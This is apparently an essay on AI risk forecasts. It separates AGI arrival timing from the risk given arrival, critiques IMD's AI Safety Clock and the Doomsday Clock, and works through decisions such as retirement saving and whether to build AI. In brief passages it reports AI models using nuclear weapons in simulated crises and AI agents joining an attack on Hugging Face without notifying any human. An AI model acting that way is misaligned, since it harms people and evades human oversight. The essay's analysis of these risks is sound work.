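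The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is a less obvious example. His headline, *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, makes the later dates sound like an announcement about doomsday. But eWeek reports that he had already dismissed the more dire scenarios as speculative fiction, so his doubts about the danger did not come from the new dates. He mainly concludes that people should reconsider what to do now, given more realistic timelines, which is a sensible use of a forecast about timing.

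### The AI Safety Clock

IMD launched its AI Safety Clock in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight. Midnight is the point at which AGI acting without human oversight could cause significant harm. The clock stood at 20 minutes a year later and at 18 minutes in March 2026.

To set it, IMD's researchers assess three features of current AI: sophistication (how well it reasons), autonomy (how well it works without people) and execution (how far it can act in the physical world, for example through infrastructure or weapons). They also assess regulation and the safety policies of AI companies. They follow over 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds and combine this information with expert opinion to produce a single number of minutes.

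IMD (2026) says that advances in AI "have raised risk", and its announcement of the clock's March move lists dozens of developments. Sorting a few of them by which part of a forecast they would change shows how many different kinds of change the clock combines.

| Development | Where it would mainly enter |
|---|---|
| Four companies released major models within 25 days | Arrival date |
| Meta signed chip deals worth over $100 billion with AMD | Arrival date |
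| AI models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises | Risk given arrival |
| Anthropic adopted a more flexible safety policy with nonbinding commitments | Risk given arrival |
| The EU began enforcing its AI law | Both, in the direction of less danger |
| The payments company Block cut over 4,000 jobs, citing AI | Neither |

IMD doesn't say how much each of these contributed to the two minutes. The clock should move towards midnight if AI companies halved the time until AGI and nothing else changed, or if AGI remained just as distant but governments abolished their safety rules. Someone who saw only the clock couldn't tell these cases apart, even though a government would need to respond to them differently.

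The definition of midnight adds to the difficulty, because uncontrolled AGI requires both that AGI arrives and that humans fail to control it. In this respect the clock resembles a fixed-date estimate, but it has no date or probability.

IMD is fairly careful in its claims. It says it doesn't predict uncontrolled AGI, and compares trying to do so to betting on a lottery when nobody is sure a ticket exists. It expects the clock's next move to depend less on another powerful model than on developments such as AI agents that work continuously across organisations with little oversight. But its announcements of the clock's moves are less cautious. When the clock jumped four minutes in September 2025, IMD (2025) said the nine-minute move over the year highlighted "the accelerating pace of risk escalation". The same news could have meant that AGI was approaching faster.

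IMD borrowed the idea from the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists created in 1947 to warn about nuclear war. Nuclear weapons already existed by then, so the clock's original movements didn't have to reflect changes in when they would arrive. In 1991, when the Cold War ended and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to cut their arsenals, the Bulletin moved the clock back to 17 minutes, its furthest from midnight. A clock of the same design for a technology that doesn't exist yet has to represent both how close the technology is and how dangerous it will be.

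Even the Doomsday Clock now has some of this problem, because it also covers AI, climate change and biotechnology. In January 2026 the Bulletin set it at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. Mint's *What is the Doomsday clock?* (2026) describes it as "not a prediction, but a call to action". A clock can work well as a call to action without separating arrival from risk, but it can't support a claim that experts have come to think AGI is more dangerous.

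### What the commentators get right

The fixed-date figure is often the one people care about. Suppose a woman of 70 and her grandson of 10 both expect to live to 90, so without an AI catastrophe she would die in 2046 and he in 2106. A forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe given arrival at 20% and assumes that any catastrophe would immediately follow arrival. After a year of fast progress, the forecaster raises the probability of arrival by 2046 from 40% to 70%, and by 2106 from 90% to 95%. The grandmother's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe rises from 8% to 14%, while her grandson's rises only from 18% to 19%.

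It would be true to tell either of them that AI had become more dangerous to people alive today. The danger would also be greater in a way that probabilities don't capture, because an earlier catastrophe takes away more of a person's life. The grandson would lose 70 years if it came in 2036, but 50 if it came in 2056. So the commentators have a good defence when they are writing about what will happen to their readers, as long as they don't also claim that researchers have discovered something worrying about AI.

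Their other defence is that earlier arrival leaves less time to act. Suppose a safety project needs eight years and would cut the risk given arrival from 20% to 10%. If forecasters now expect AI in six years instead of ten, the project will finish too late and the risk will stay at 20%. In that case, earlier arrival does make AI more dangerous. But without such a project, the same change of date would not affect the risk given arrival, so commentators who make this argument should say what people would have done with the extra time.

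The *AI 2027* forecasters make a version of this argument themselves. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes their proposal, published that July, to delay superintelligence until 2040 so the world is ready for it. They would slow research, require more transparency from AI companies and spread power across more companies and countries. They evidently think a deliberate delay would make superintelligence safer. A forecast of slow progress doesn't by itself bring about any of those measures, so eWeek's phrase about buying humanity time is accurate only if people use the time to prepare.

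Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, gives separate evidence for earlier arrival and for greater danger in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026). Tang quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, on the possibility that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But to argue that the danger is serious, Tang cites how AI behaves, noting that none of the agents that joined the July attack on Hugging Face tried to notify a human. This behavior would be worrying even if superintelligence were fifty years away.

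### Which figure suits which decision

The fixed-date figure suits decisions tied to a particular date. International Business Times UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026) reports that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stopped saving because he thinks AI could cause human extinction within the next decade. If you are deciding whether to save, you want to know how likely you are to be alive when you retire. It doesn't matter much whether a 16% chance of extinction by then comes from an 80% chance of arrival and a 20% risk given arrival, or the other way round.

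A 16% chance that you will never spend the money lowers its expected value by only 16%, so a decision like Soares's probably requires a much higher chance of catastrophe. How the 16% breaks down also matters somewhat. If AI has an 80% chance of arriving and a 20% chance of causing catastrophe if it does, there is a 64% chance that it arrives and you survive. Your savings might then be worth far more, or you might not need them. With the two numbers reversed, the chance that AI arrives and you survive is only 4%.

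Governments also need dated estimates to set deadlines. Tang quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. A government that believed him would know that rules taking effect in 2040 would come too late to prevent that part of the risk. It could also compare his estimate with the chance of a severe pandemic over the same ten years when deciding how to divide its budget. Estimates for several end dates are more useful for these purposes than an estimate for one, because a single estimate for 2100 doesn't show whether the danger is concentrated in the 2030s or the 2090s.

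Someone deciding whether to build advanced AI needs to know the risk given arrival. Suppose a company's directors would accept at most a 10% risk of catastrophe, and they read a forecast that gives 10% by 2100. If the forecaster multiplied a 50% chance of arrival by a 20% risk given arrival, building the AI would carry twice the risk they accept. The 10% accounts for a 50% chance that nobody builds advanced AI this century, which the directors would eliminate by building it.

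The decision also depends on rivals. Suppose the company's own AI would carry a 20% risk, and that if the company holds back, a less careful rival has a 60% chance of building one with a 25% risk. Holding back leaves a 15% risk, so building adds five percentage points. But if the rival is 90% likely to build, holding back leaves a 22.5% risk, and the company would reduce the total risk by building first. The directors therefore need separate estimates of how dangerous each system would be and how likely the rival is to build. They also have an incentive to believe that their own system is safer.

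How much safety work is enough also depends on the risk given arrival. Suppose the AI has a 5% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by then if it does. If a regulator limited the chance of catastrophe by 2050 to 1%, developers would already meet the limit and would seem to have no work to do. If the regulator applied the same limit to the risk given arrival, they would have to cut that risk from 20% to 1%. A forecast of later arrival, like the one in January 2026, would give them more time, but they would still have to reduce the risk by just as much.
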